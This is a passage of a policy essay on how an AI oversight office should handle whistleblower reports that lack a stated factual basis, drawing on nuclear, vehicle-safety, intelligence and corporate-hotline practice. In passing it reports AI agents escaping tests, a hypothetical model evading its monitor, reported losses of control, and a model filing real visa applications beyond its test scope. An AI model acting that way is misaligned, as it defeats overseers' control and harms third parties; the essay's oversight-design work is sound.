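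How often petitions succeed depends on what counts as success. According to slides that an outside speaker presented in February 2018 and the NRC (2018) published, there had been 412 petitions since 1975. The agency granted 95 at least in part, denied 51 but took some action on the subject, and denied the other 266. So 35 percent had some result, though according to the slides, petitions often duplicate work already under way.

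In a 2012 *Memorandum and Order*, a panel of judges from the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board reviewed a similar count. The judges had asked the staff to list only cases in which petitioners got the substance of what they wanted. The staff instead listed 142 decisions, out of 387, that had led to some action or reflected action already taken. The judges found that the staff had granted just two petitions in full, and that one of those had led only to an order for a report about compliance with an antitrust ruling. They told the staff to redo the list.

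One of the judges, Rosenthal, also questioned whether a petition is a "realistic alternative" to a hearing. The commissioners replied in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) that petitioners can obtain full or partial relief "or written reasons why the requested relief is not warranted". The second half of that reply is more persuasive than the first. Written reasons help a petitioner who would otherwise hear nothing, and people who report to Cal OES have no right to them. Still, they are a modest benefit for someone who has had to assemble a factual case in public.

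The inspector general also found that staff had difficulty applying the criteria for accepting petitions, partly because the criteria were open to interpretation. The auditors thought staff might be rejecting some petitions they should have accepted. Some employees had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Petitioners complained that the people judging a challenge to an NRC decision were often the people who had made it. Management agreed with the findings, and the 2019 handbook clarified the criteria. The NRC (2021) held its third public meeting on further changes in June 2021. NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* listed only two petitions under consideration in July 2025.

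The allegation programme does ask for facts at a later stage, in cases where a worker says that her employer punished her for raising a safety concern. Before investigating, staff check for four things: that she raised the concern, that the employer took action against her, that the people responsible knew she had raised it, and that this was at least part of their reason. Her facts need only support a reasonable inference. In 2024, 41 percent of the discrimination concerns about reactors met this standard.

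The third item concerns what somebody else knew, so it poses the same problem that an AI reporter faces in alleging concealment. The NRC handles this by accepting an inference about that knowledge and applying the test only before opening an investigation that can take a year. A worker who can't meet the test has still put her concern on record.

Those records are useful in bulk. According to NRC tables, allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 21 in 2024, then fell to three in 2025. The agency watches for such jumps in reports from people on site, and assumes anonymous reports come from them too, because workers who trust their managers usually take problems to them first. At Saint Lucie, it confirmed that operations staff had become reluctant to raise concerns. A developer whose engineers suddenly start writing to the state might have the same problem,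 even if no single message could justify a review.

### Cars: one petition or many complaints

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also has both an easy reporting channel and a demanding one. The demanding one, under Part 552 of its regulations, lets anyone petition for an investigation of a vehicle defect. The petition must give the petitioner's name and address, describe the order that the agency should issue, and state facts "which it is claimed establish that an order is necessary". Staff then conduct a technical review, which may be limited to information the agency already has or may include questions to the manufacturer. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. It may consider its own resources and priorities, so even a petition with detailed facts may not lead to an investigation.

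A petition about Tesla shows a strength and a drawback of this arrangement. In late 2019, an investor named Brian Sparks asked NHTSA to recall Tesla cars because of sudden unintended acceleration, citing well over a hundred complaints from owners. The press reported that he was shorting Tesla's stock. NHTSA examined the complaints and the data recorded in the cars, and denied the petition in January 2021, well past the 120-day deadline. In every crash for which it had data, it found that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

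Supporters of a stated-basis rule worry about reporters like Sparks, who stood to gain from an official inquiry. His petition met the requirement, and NHTSA spent more than a year on it. But because the petition stated its facts, NHTSA could settle the matter by going through the crashes one at a time and explaining publicly why they didn't show a defect. That helped Tesla more than a silent rejection would have.

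Ordinary owners don't have to write petitions. They fill in a short complaint about what happened to their car, and they needn't know the cause. One complaint about a stalled engine is weak evidence of a defect, but many about the same model can be strong evidence. Suppose a model of a certain age and popularity would normally draw 10 complaints a year about stalling, and one year it draws 30. If complaints arrive independently of each other, that would happen by chance only about once in four million times. (These numbers are invented, and press coverage can make complaints arrive in waves.)

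General Motors' faulty ignition switches show how a regulator can miss a defect when the manufacturer hides what it knows. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007, a NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that hadn't opened in Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions. He cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the field. His colleagues decided against it because the rate of reported airbag failures didn't stand out from that of similar cars. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, and in 2015 it admitted concealing the defect from NHTSA and agreed to pay $900 million.

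The owners had reported the effects accurately, but none of them could have stated a basis for alleging concealment. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, found one when he compared the ignition switch from her car with a newer replacement. The two switches had the same part number but differed inside. Someone had changed the part without changing its number, which suggested that people at the company knew about the fault. The engineer could make this comparison because anyone can buy a spare switch. Outsiders can compare two public versions of an AI model in a similar way, but they can't buy a copy of an unreleased one.

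NHTSA's own screening had weaknesses too. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had received about 78,000 complaints in 2014, and that a single employee did the first sorting and passed on about a tenth of them. Under such pressure, screeners apply a higher threshold than the low one set in writing, and complainants never learn what the actual threshold was. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations.

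### The intelligence complaint of 2019

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who oversees the US spy agencies, had a complaint form that asked people how they knew what they were reporting. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee used the form to complain that President Donald Trump was seeking Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The complaint centred on a telephone call between Trump and Ukraine's president on July 25. The employee had not heard the call and wrote, "I was not a direct witness to most of the events described."

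By law, an intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can first take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it "appears credible". The law doesn't require first-hand knowledge. But guidance that accompanied the complaint form said, under the heading "First-hand Information Required", that the office could not pass on complaints based on second-hand knowledge. In September, The Federalist, a conservative news site, reported that the office had replaced the form with one that lacked this section. Trump and his supporters said officials had changed the rules to let the complaint through.

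The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, responded in a public statement on September 30. He said that the complainant had used the old form and ticked two boxes, one for direct knowledge and one for information from other employees. He also said that his office could not add a condition that was not in the law, and that it had not turned anyone away for lack of first-hand knowledge since he took over in May 2018. He conceded that the guidance could give readers the wrong impression, and said that his office had revised it partly because of press questions about the complaint.

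Atkinson's answer covers people who filed a complaint, but it leaves out anyone who read the guidance, decided that a colleague's account wasn't good enough, and never filed. Even without a change in the law, an AI office could make the same mistake by putting a discouraging sentence next to a box on its website.

The office had made a preliminary review of the complaint and judged it within the time allowed. Atkinson wrote that the complainant had subject-matter expertise and official, authorised access to information, and that other information his staff gathered supported the allegation. He did not ask for the record of the call, because he thought he could decide without it. He also noted signs of an arguable political bias on the complainant's part, but they didn't change his conclusion.

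When Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, assessed the 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, he let second-hand knowledge count and then looked for support elsewhere, including the whistleblower's position. An AI office would make a similar assessment when deciding whether to open a review. On September 25, the White House released a memorandum of the call, which confirmed that Trump had asked for an investigation of his rival Joe Biden. By then, the Justice Department had concluded that the complaint's subject fell outside the legal definition of an urgent concern, and the acting intelligence director had held the complaint back from Congress until late September. A report can have a good factual basis and still fail because the law doesn't cover its subject, as an engineer's report might under SB 53's definition of a critical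 safety incident.

### What company hotlines show

The 2019 dispute led two accounting researchers, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, to comment publicly on second-hand reports. They had studied about two million internal reports by employees of more than a thousand US public companies, using data from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and complaint-management software. In a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, they wrote that managers were nearly 50% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones.

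That contradicts the usual ranking of first-hand accounts above second-hand ones. But it doesn't show that hearing about an event makes someone more reliable than seeing it. Many first-hand hotline reports concern personal disputes, such as an argument with a supervisor, which an investigator may be unable to settle. Someone who passes on another person's story has usually decided that it is serious enough to report.

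A hypothetical example shows how much the subject of reports can affect substantiation rates. Suppose managers substantiate 35 percent of personal grievances and 60 percent of reports about accounting, whether the reports are first-hand or second-hand. If 900 of 1,000 first-hand reports are grievances and the other 100 concern accounting, managers substantiate 375, or 37.5 percent. If 60 of 200 second-hand reports are grievances and the other 140 concern accounting, they substantiate 105, or 52.5 percent. The second-hand reports look 40 percent more reliable, but the difference comes entirely from their subjects. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing reports on the same subject, but they can't observe the second-hand stories that people decided not to pass on.

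A strict first-hand rule would also change which reports arrive. In the earlier example, the salesman's friend might have been too frightened to write. If the office had told the salesman that only witnesses could report, it would probably have heard from neither of them.

NAVEX, which publishes a yearly benchmark, has consistently found that organisations substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones. The edition covering 2024 draws on more than two million reports from about 4,000 organisations, and the typical organisation substantiated a little under half of the reports it closed. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work, but the lower rate for anonymous reports doesn't obviously serve that interest.

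Part of the gap may come from dishonest or careless reporters who prefer to stay anonymous. Another part comes from cases where an anonymous reporter never returns to answer the investigator's questions. The investigator may then have to close the case without learning whether the report was true, and it counts as unsubstantiated. People with the most to fear may also choose anonymity more often, and their employers may work harder to hide what they describe. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

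In all of these figures, "substantiated" means that someone working for the accused company agreed with the report. That is a reasonable measure for expense fraud, where the company is usually the victim. But when a report accuses senior managers of concealment, the people judging it may answer to those managers, so a low rate could mean that the reports were wrong or that the cover-up worked. The NRC's rates are better evidence on this point because its staff don't work for the plant.

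### What carries over to AI

OSHA can act on a brief description because an inspector can visit the workplace, and a hazard such as an unguarded saw will probably still be there a week later. If an AI agent escapes from a test in March, the only evidence left by November is records on the developer's computers. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to enter the developer's offices and read them. By comparison, the NRC has inspectors who work permanently at nuclear plants and can check a vague allegation during an ordinary shift.

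OSHA's inquiry procedure doesn't require an inspector at first, so an AI office could borrow more of it. The office would send the allegation to the developer, ask for a reply with records, and show the reply to the person who made the report. An engineer who had read the transcript could recognise a false answer. The procedure would work less well for victims and watchdog groups, who couldn't tell whether the answer was true. It would also warn a dishonest developer that someone had reported it. Trade secrets could make it hard for the office to share the reply with anyone outside the company.

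Pooling reports about AI developers is harder still. NHTSA can compare thousands of nearly identical cars, and it knows roughly how many complaints to expect. There are only a few frontier developers, their agents run different tasks under different controls, and no one outside the companies knows how many tests they run. Suppose an office normally receives one report a year about escapes at a developer, then receives three in one year. Three or more reports would arrive by chance in about 8 percent of years. Reports also tripled in the example of the stalling cars, but the probability of that happening by chance was one in four million.

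AI developers have more incidents to pool. California says OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control, which might be enough to show which controls fail most often. An authority that received near-miss reports from every developer could compare an outsider's thin report with them. It might also notice that one company reported far fewer near misses than its rivals. That could mean the company had better controls or was reporting less honestly, so it would justify asking questions but not a finding of concealment.

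The NRC oversees a whole industry of complicated, secretive sites but receives fewer than 300 allegations a year, while the SEC receives tens of thousands of tips. If each of the 261 allegations in 2024 had taken 150 hours, the total would have been about 39,000 hours, or full-time work for around 22 people. Most would take much less. Frontier AI developers employ fewer people than the nuclear industry does, so a modest office could well be able to read all the reports from insiders. But a public portal for complaints about AI will also attract people who know how to produce machine-written reports in bulk, which nuclear workers have little reason to send to the NRC.

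## Alternatives to a fixed bar

Under a fixed bar, an official decides once, on the day a report arrives, whether she must review it or may ignore it. OSHA already takes an intermediate step when a complaint doesn't justify an inspection, which is to write to the employer about it. An office that receives reports about AI developers could go further and use the facts in each report to decide how far to pursue it, how soon to start, and what to ask the reporter next.

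### A standard that rises with each step

Under a graduated standard, the reporter sends whatever she has, and the office chooses among four responses.

1. It logs the report, which requires no factual basis at all.
2. It asks the developer a question. For this, the report needs a claim that would amount to concealment if true, in terms clear enough for the developer to answer.
3. It orders the developer to preserve records. The report now has to show which records matter, for instance by naming a month and a team.
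4. It compels the developer to hand the records over. This needs facts that bear on whether the developer knew, and some reason to trust them.

The steps run roughly from the least to the most burdensome for the developer, but that isn't always the best order to take them in. Keeping a log takes a company very little effort, and nobody can recover one it has deleted. If an official asks on Monday about a test run in May but doesn't order the records preserved until Friday, a dishonest manager has four days to delete them. The official should send the order before the question or with it.

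Even then, an order to keep records reveals what the office has heard if it names the test. A general retention rule would avoid this. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that the law specify what data every frontier developer must keep. The office would then need targeted orders only for records the rule didn't cover.

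The Institute for Law & AI favours protecting anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, because it wants employees to come forward before a concern turns into concrete harm. Its argument is about retaliation, but it also supports a low threshold for the early steps. An office that demanded much more than reasonable cause before asking its first question would lose most of the benefit of hearing about concerns early.

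At the other end, a government might order a developer to stop training a model. Wiblin, a podcast host who has seen leaked text, says in the critical account *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill with a very high standard for such orders. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to sign off personally on a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The case would have to establish an imminent risk, explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing milder would work. Any order would expire after 45 days.

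A company could lose months of work because of a mistaken order, so a demanding standard makes some sense at this step. But Wiblin says the draft would also bar states from requiring developers to report incidents. The government would then need very specific facts to stop a model but have fewer ways to learn them.

A graduated standard can fail if officials stop at the second step, asking the developer a question, accepting the answer and closing the file. The law could prevent this by requiring them to take the next step whenever the reporter gives a specific reason to think the answer is false. In California that would usually mean involving the Attorney General, since Cal OES has no subpoena power of its own.

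### Asking for what is missing

Many reports lack a stated source only because the reporter didn't think to mention it. One alternative is to give reporters a right to complete a deficient report. The office tells the reporter which element is missing, within perhaps ten days, and can't close the report for lacking that element until she has had a month to reply. The EU has a similar rule for incomplete alerts from its scientific panel.

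When an employee completes her report in a second message, the report should keep the date of the first. If her employer dismisses her between the two messages, she may need to prove that she reported before the dismissal.

A careless request can put the reporter in danger. If the office asks for the transcript, she may open a folder she has never used before, and the company's access records will show it. The official should ask only for what the reporter already knows, such as whether she saw the test or heard about it. If only the developer could supply the missing fact, the official should mark it as unavailable and look for it herself. Otherwise the reporter will lose her case over something she had no way to learn.

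People who send reports in bulk could also abuse this right. Two people together sent the SEC 12,000 tips in one year. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one official. Combining each sender's reports into one file would limit this abuse too.

Completing an anonymous report requires a two-way channel. The reporter receives a code when she files and uses it to open an inbox where she can answer the official's questions. The AI Office's tool already works this way. Similarly, SB 53 requires large developers to have internal anonymous channels that give the reporter monthly updates. The Institute for Law & AI values these updates because they let an employee see whether the company is taking her concern seriously and go elsewhere if it isn't. A state office could give her the same choice by telling her when it closes her report.

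With each answer, a reporter also reveals a little more about who she is to the office and anyone who gets into its files. An official can reduce the risk of exposing her by asking what kind of record would settle the matter before asking who attended the meeting. Some reporters will never log in again, perhaps because they are frightened or have lost the code. The official should then judge the report on what it already contains, since a reporter's silence doesn't show that the report was false.

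### Ranking reports and drawing lots

An office can also use the basis a reporter gives for her claims to decide which reports to read first. The reporter does nothing differently. The official grades her evidence of the failure and her evidence of the concealment, then weighs both against the harm she describes. A vague warning that an AI agent is now operating outside human control could take priority over a well-documented complaint about a missing document from last year.

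If there are always better reports waiting, the ones at the bottom of the queue never reach an official, and nobody has to take responsibility for rejecting them. The earlier example of 1,000 reports supported reviewing reports with a stated basis first and choosing from the rest at random. Under that approach, the office reaches bare reports only if it has reviews left over, so an office that wants to be sure of looking at some has to reserve places for them in advance.

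Suppose a state agency reserves 20 of its 200 reviews for reports that lack a factual basis. Each month, officials combine duplicates, so that nobody can improve their chances by sending the same report repeatedly, and then draw from these reports at random. They must review each one they draw as far as the available facts allow. For many, that will mean searching the state's own files and asking the developer one question, and these steps may reveal nothing even if the report is true.

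The draw would also show how often bare reports are true, which an office that ignores them can't learn, but it would take time. If 5 percent of bare reports were true and every review uncovered the truth, an office that reviewed 20 a year would still find no true reports in about 36 percent of years.

### Acting less predictably

Suppose a manager tells the five people in his meeting that if the state ever asks about the May test, none of them will work in the industry again. If the state asks only after someone has reported, and the threat keeps all five quiet, the state never asks and he never has to punish anybody.

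*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority, a possible wrongdoer, and an insider whose reports nobody can verify. The possible wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the insider if the authority intervenes. The more closely the authority's actions follow her reports, the more they reveal about what she said, and the better he can target his threat. An authority that is too responsive therefore stops receiving information. To prevent this, it has to weaken the link between reports and actions, for example by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one.

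Blurring the link between reports and questions makes it harder for a manager to tell whether somebody talked. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any quarter that someone reports a particular developer. If the office questions the developer only after a report, the manager can be certain after any question that somebody talked. Now suppose the office asks in 80 percent of the quarters with a report and 20 percent of those without. The chance that somebody talked, given a question, is then only about 31 percent, because 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) is about 0.31. If the manager still punishes his team after every question, he will be punishing people who kept quiet more than two-thirds of the time. He will lose good engineers, and those who remain will learn that silence doesn't protect them.

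This protection requires the office to question developers that nobody has accused and to leave some true reports without a visible response. The office can still comply with a law that makes review compulsory, because it only needs to obscure the steps a developer can see. An official can read the safety framework and search the state's files on the day a report arrives. She can then include her question in a routine quarterly request for every frontier developer to list the evaluations it stopped early or ruled invalid. There are few such developers, so this would take little effort, and the request itself would reveal nothing about who had complained.

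Experiments suggest that this kind of cover makes people more willing to report. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh to survey its workers by telephone. One version of the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody who saw a complaint could be sure that the worker had made it. Reporting of physical harassment rose from 1.5 percent to nearly 6 percent, and of sexual harassment from 1.8 percent to nearly 7 percent. Removing the names of workers' teams from the answers had no significant effect. In the laboratory experiments in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, distorting answers this way also worked better than asking people directly.

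An office that receives reports can't exactly copy the survey method of adding false complaints to real ones. Researchers can use it because they want an overall rate and know how many false complaints they added, but no official should put an invented account of a safety test in a file of real reports.

### Holding a report until another matches it

Many people would support an accusation but don't want to be the first to make it. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that a reporter deposit her account with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it to the authority only when a set number of other people have accused the same person. She doesn't know whether anyone has gone before her, so she can't simply copy an earlier account. She can still report directly at any time, and her deposit preserves what she remembered when the events were fresh.

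Ayres and Unkovic, two legal scholars, wrote mainly about sexual harassment at universities, though they think escrow could also help people who report corporate misconduct. They simulated an escrow that releases complaints once it holds two. They assumed that without the escrow, one victim in ten would complain directly. With it, they assumed, 5 percent of those victims would switch to the escrow, and 15 percent of those who would have stayed silent would use it. They chose these figures after informally asking professors and students.

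| | Without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harasser faces an investigation | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| The same, if he has harassed only one person | 10% | 9.5% |
| The same, if he has harassed four people | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Chance of an investigation if 70% of victims would complain directly | 94.6% | 93.8% |

Nearly three-quarters of the deposits in the main simulation had no match. Requiring three complaints instead of two raised that share to 97 percent. Escrow therefore helps most where few people report openly and several know about the wrongdoing.

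The same assumptions give a rough idea of what escrow might do at an AI company. If five people know about an order to hide a test, escrow raises the chance of a review from about 41 percent to 50 percent. If only one person outside management knows, escrow lowers the chance slightly, because no one else can make a deposit that matches hers.

Matching reports in escrow is also harder for concealment than for harassment. Two victims of the same professor usually describe separate acts, but two employees who describe the same test may have heard about it from the same friend. The intermediary can detect this only if both say how they know, so even escrow works better when reports state their basis.

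An escrow for AI reports would need an exception for urgent risks, such as an escaped agent that might do more damage while a report is held. Waiting can also be unfair to the accused. Ayres and Unkovic point out that the accuser's account is preserved while the accused's evidence deteriorates, and they suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts. When a developer rules a test invalid, for example, it could deposit its reasons that same day. They also worry that people might deposit false complaints to find out whether others exist, and a manager trying to identify a whistleblower would have good reason to do so.

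Several accusations may prove less than they seem to. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a preliminary paper, models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence. If the punishment is severe, witnesses' reports can become almost worthless as evidence. Offenders in the model behave in ways that make one witness less likely to have something to report when another does. The result is about convictions, so it doesn't count against using a match to open a review, but officials shouldn't treat the match as proof.

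### Giving people more to state

A developer could keep a numbered log of safety incidents and near misses and open it to auditors. The engineer would then only need to say that the log has no entry for May 14, and an auditor could check that without learning who she was. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests trials of safe harbours that reward companies for early, candid reporting, and independent investigations of the most serious events. It reasons that current laws didn't reliably bring the year's incidents to light. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation.

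GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that shows why. In tests in May and August, an Anthropic model couldn't load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. If it hadn't, a clerk might well have seen no sign that the applications were connected to an AI company.

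The federal government has begun to act on incident reporting. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. In Congress, a July bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a voluntary incident-reporting system, and the House's defence bill includes a Pentagon reporting programme with whistleblower protections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These measures do not appear to specify when an official must look into an outsider's allegation.

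Precise public promises help people who have no access at all. A developer could commit to stating in every system card how many evaluations it had stopped early or ruled invalid, even if the number was zero. If a card reported zero, an engineer who had run such an evaluation could point out the contradiction. If these promises are voluntary, the company that makes the most precise ones will attract the most complaints. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage by applying to every company.

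### What the evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has gone further in practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

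Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

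Even METR can't see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material matters most here, because a company deciding whether to disclose a failure will often consult its lawyers. An evaluator might document the failure completely and still never see the messages that would show why the company kept quiet.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of late September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

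Critics question how independent these reviews can be. Reuters reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that any redactions and limits on access be disclosed. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group.

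Private interviews could help an engineer who is afraid to write to the state, provided that talking to an evaluator is safe. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who help AI whistleblowers, doubt that it is. They describe how OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after its president signed the accord. One had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which the researchers deny. Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that under voluntary arrangements a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Whoever is right about the firings, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

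### The hidden evaluation, step by step

In the invented case, a model evaded its monitor in a May test, and the July release report omitted that test. Under a graduated system with a retention rule, a two-way inbox and a routine quarterly request to all developers, the Attorney General would handle anything that needed a subpoena.

| Report | What the office does first | What the developer sees | What justifies the next step |
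|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Logs it, checks the framework and release report, and asks the reporter which test he means | Only the routine request | A useful answer, selection in the draw, or a May test on the developer's list that the release report omits |
| Second-hand | Asks the salesman what his friend does and whether the friend saw the test | The routine request, and perhaps an order to keep evaluation records from several months | The friend's own account, or a list with no abandoned test in May |
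| First-hand | Makes sure the developer keeps both logs and the message thread, then asks about all invalid runs in May | A question about a particular month | The engineer identifies a false statement in the reply |
| Documented | Checks whether the copies are consistent, then asks the Attorney General to demand every draft of the release report | A subpoena | The drafts show who removed the paragraph |

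Requesting every draft protects the engineer, because asking only for the one she copied would show the company which document had leaked. The request could still narrow the company's search for her if few people had access to the drafts.

The system would be slow. The person who filed the bare report might have 30 days to answer, and the next routine request might be nearly three months away, so the developer might not have to say anything for four months. Under a fixed bar, an official would have closed the report the same day. The delay may do little harm if the report concerns a test that ended in May, but an office couldn't handle a report of an agent still at large this way.

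Officials would also have a lot of discretion. One might think the salesman's account justified a preservation order, while another might wait to hear from the salesman's friend. An official who wanted to avoid a quarrel with a powerful company could keep asking it questions for a year without going further. Requiring officials to give written reasons for each decision to stop, and having a second official review those reasons, would limit this but take more staff time.

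Once the engineer's report led to a question about May, a dishonest developer would know roughly what the state had heard. The retention rule would protect the logs, but the managers could still agree on an innocent explanation before anyone interviewed them. An official could try to speak to them the day the question went out, though Cal OES has no power to make them answer.
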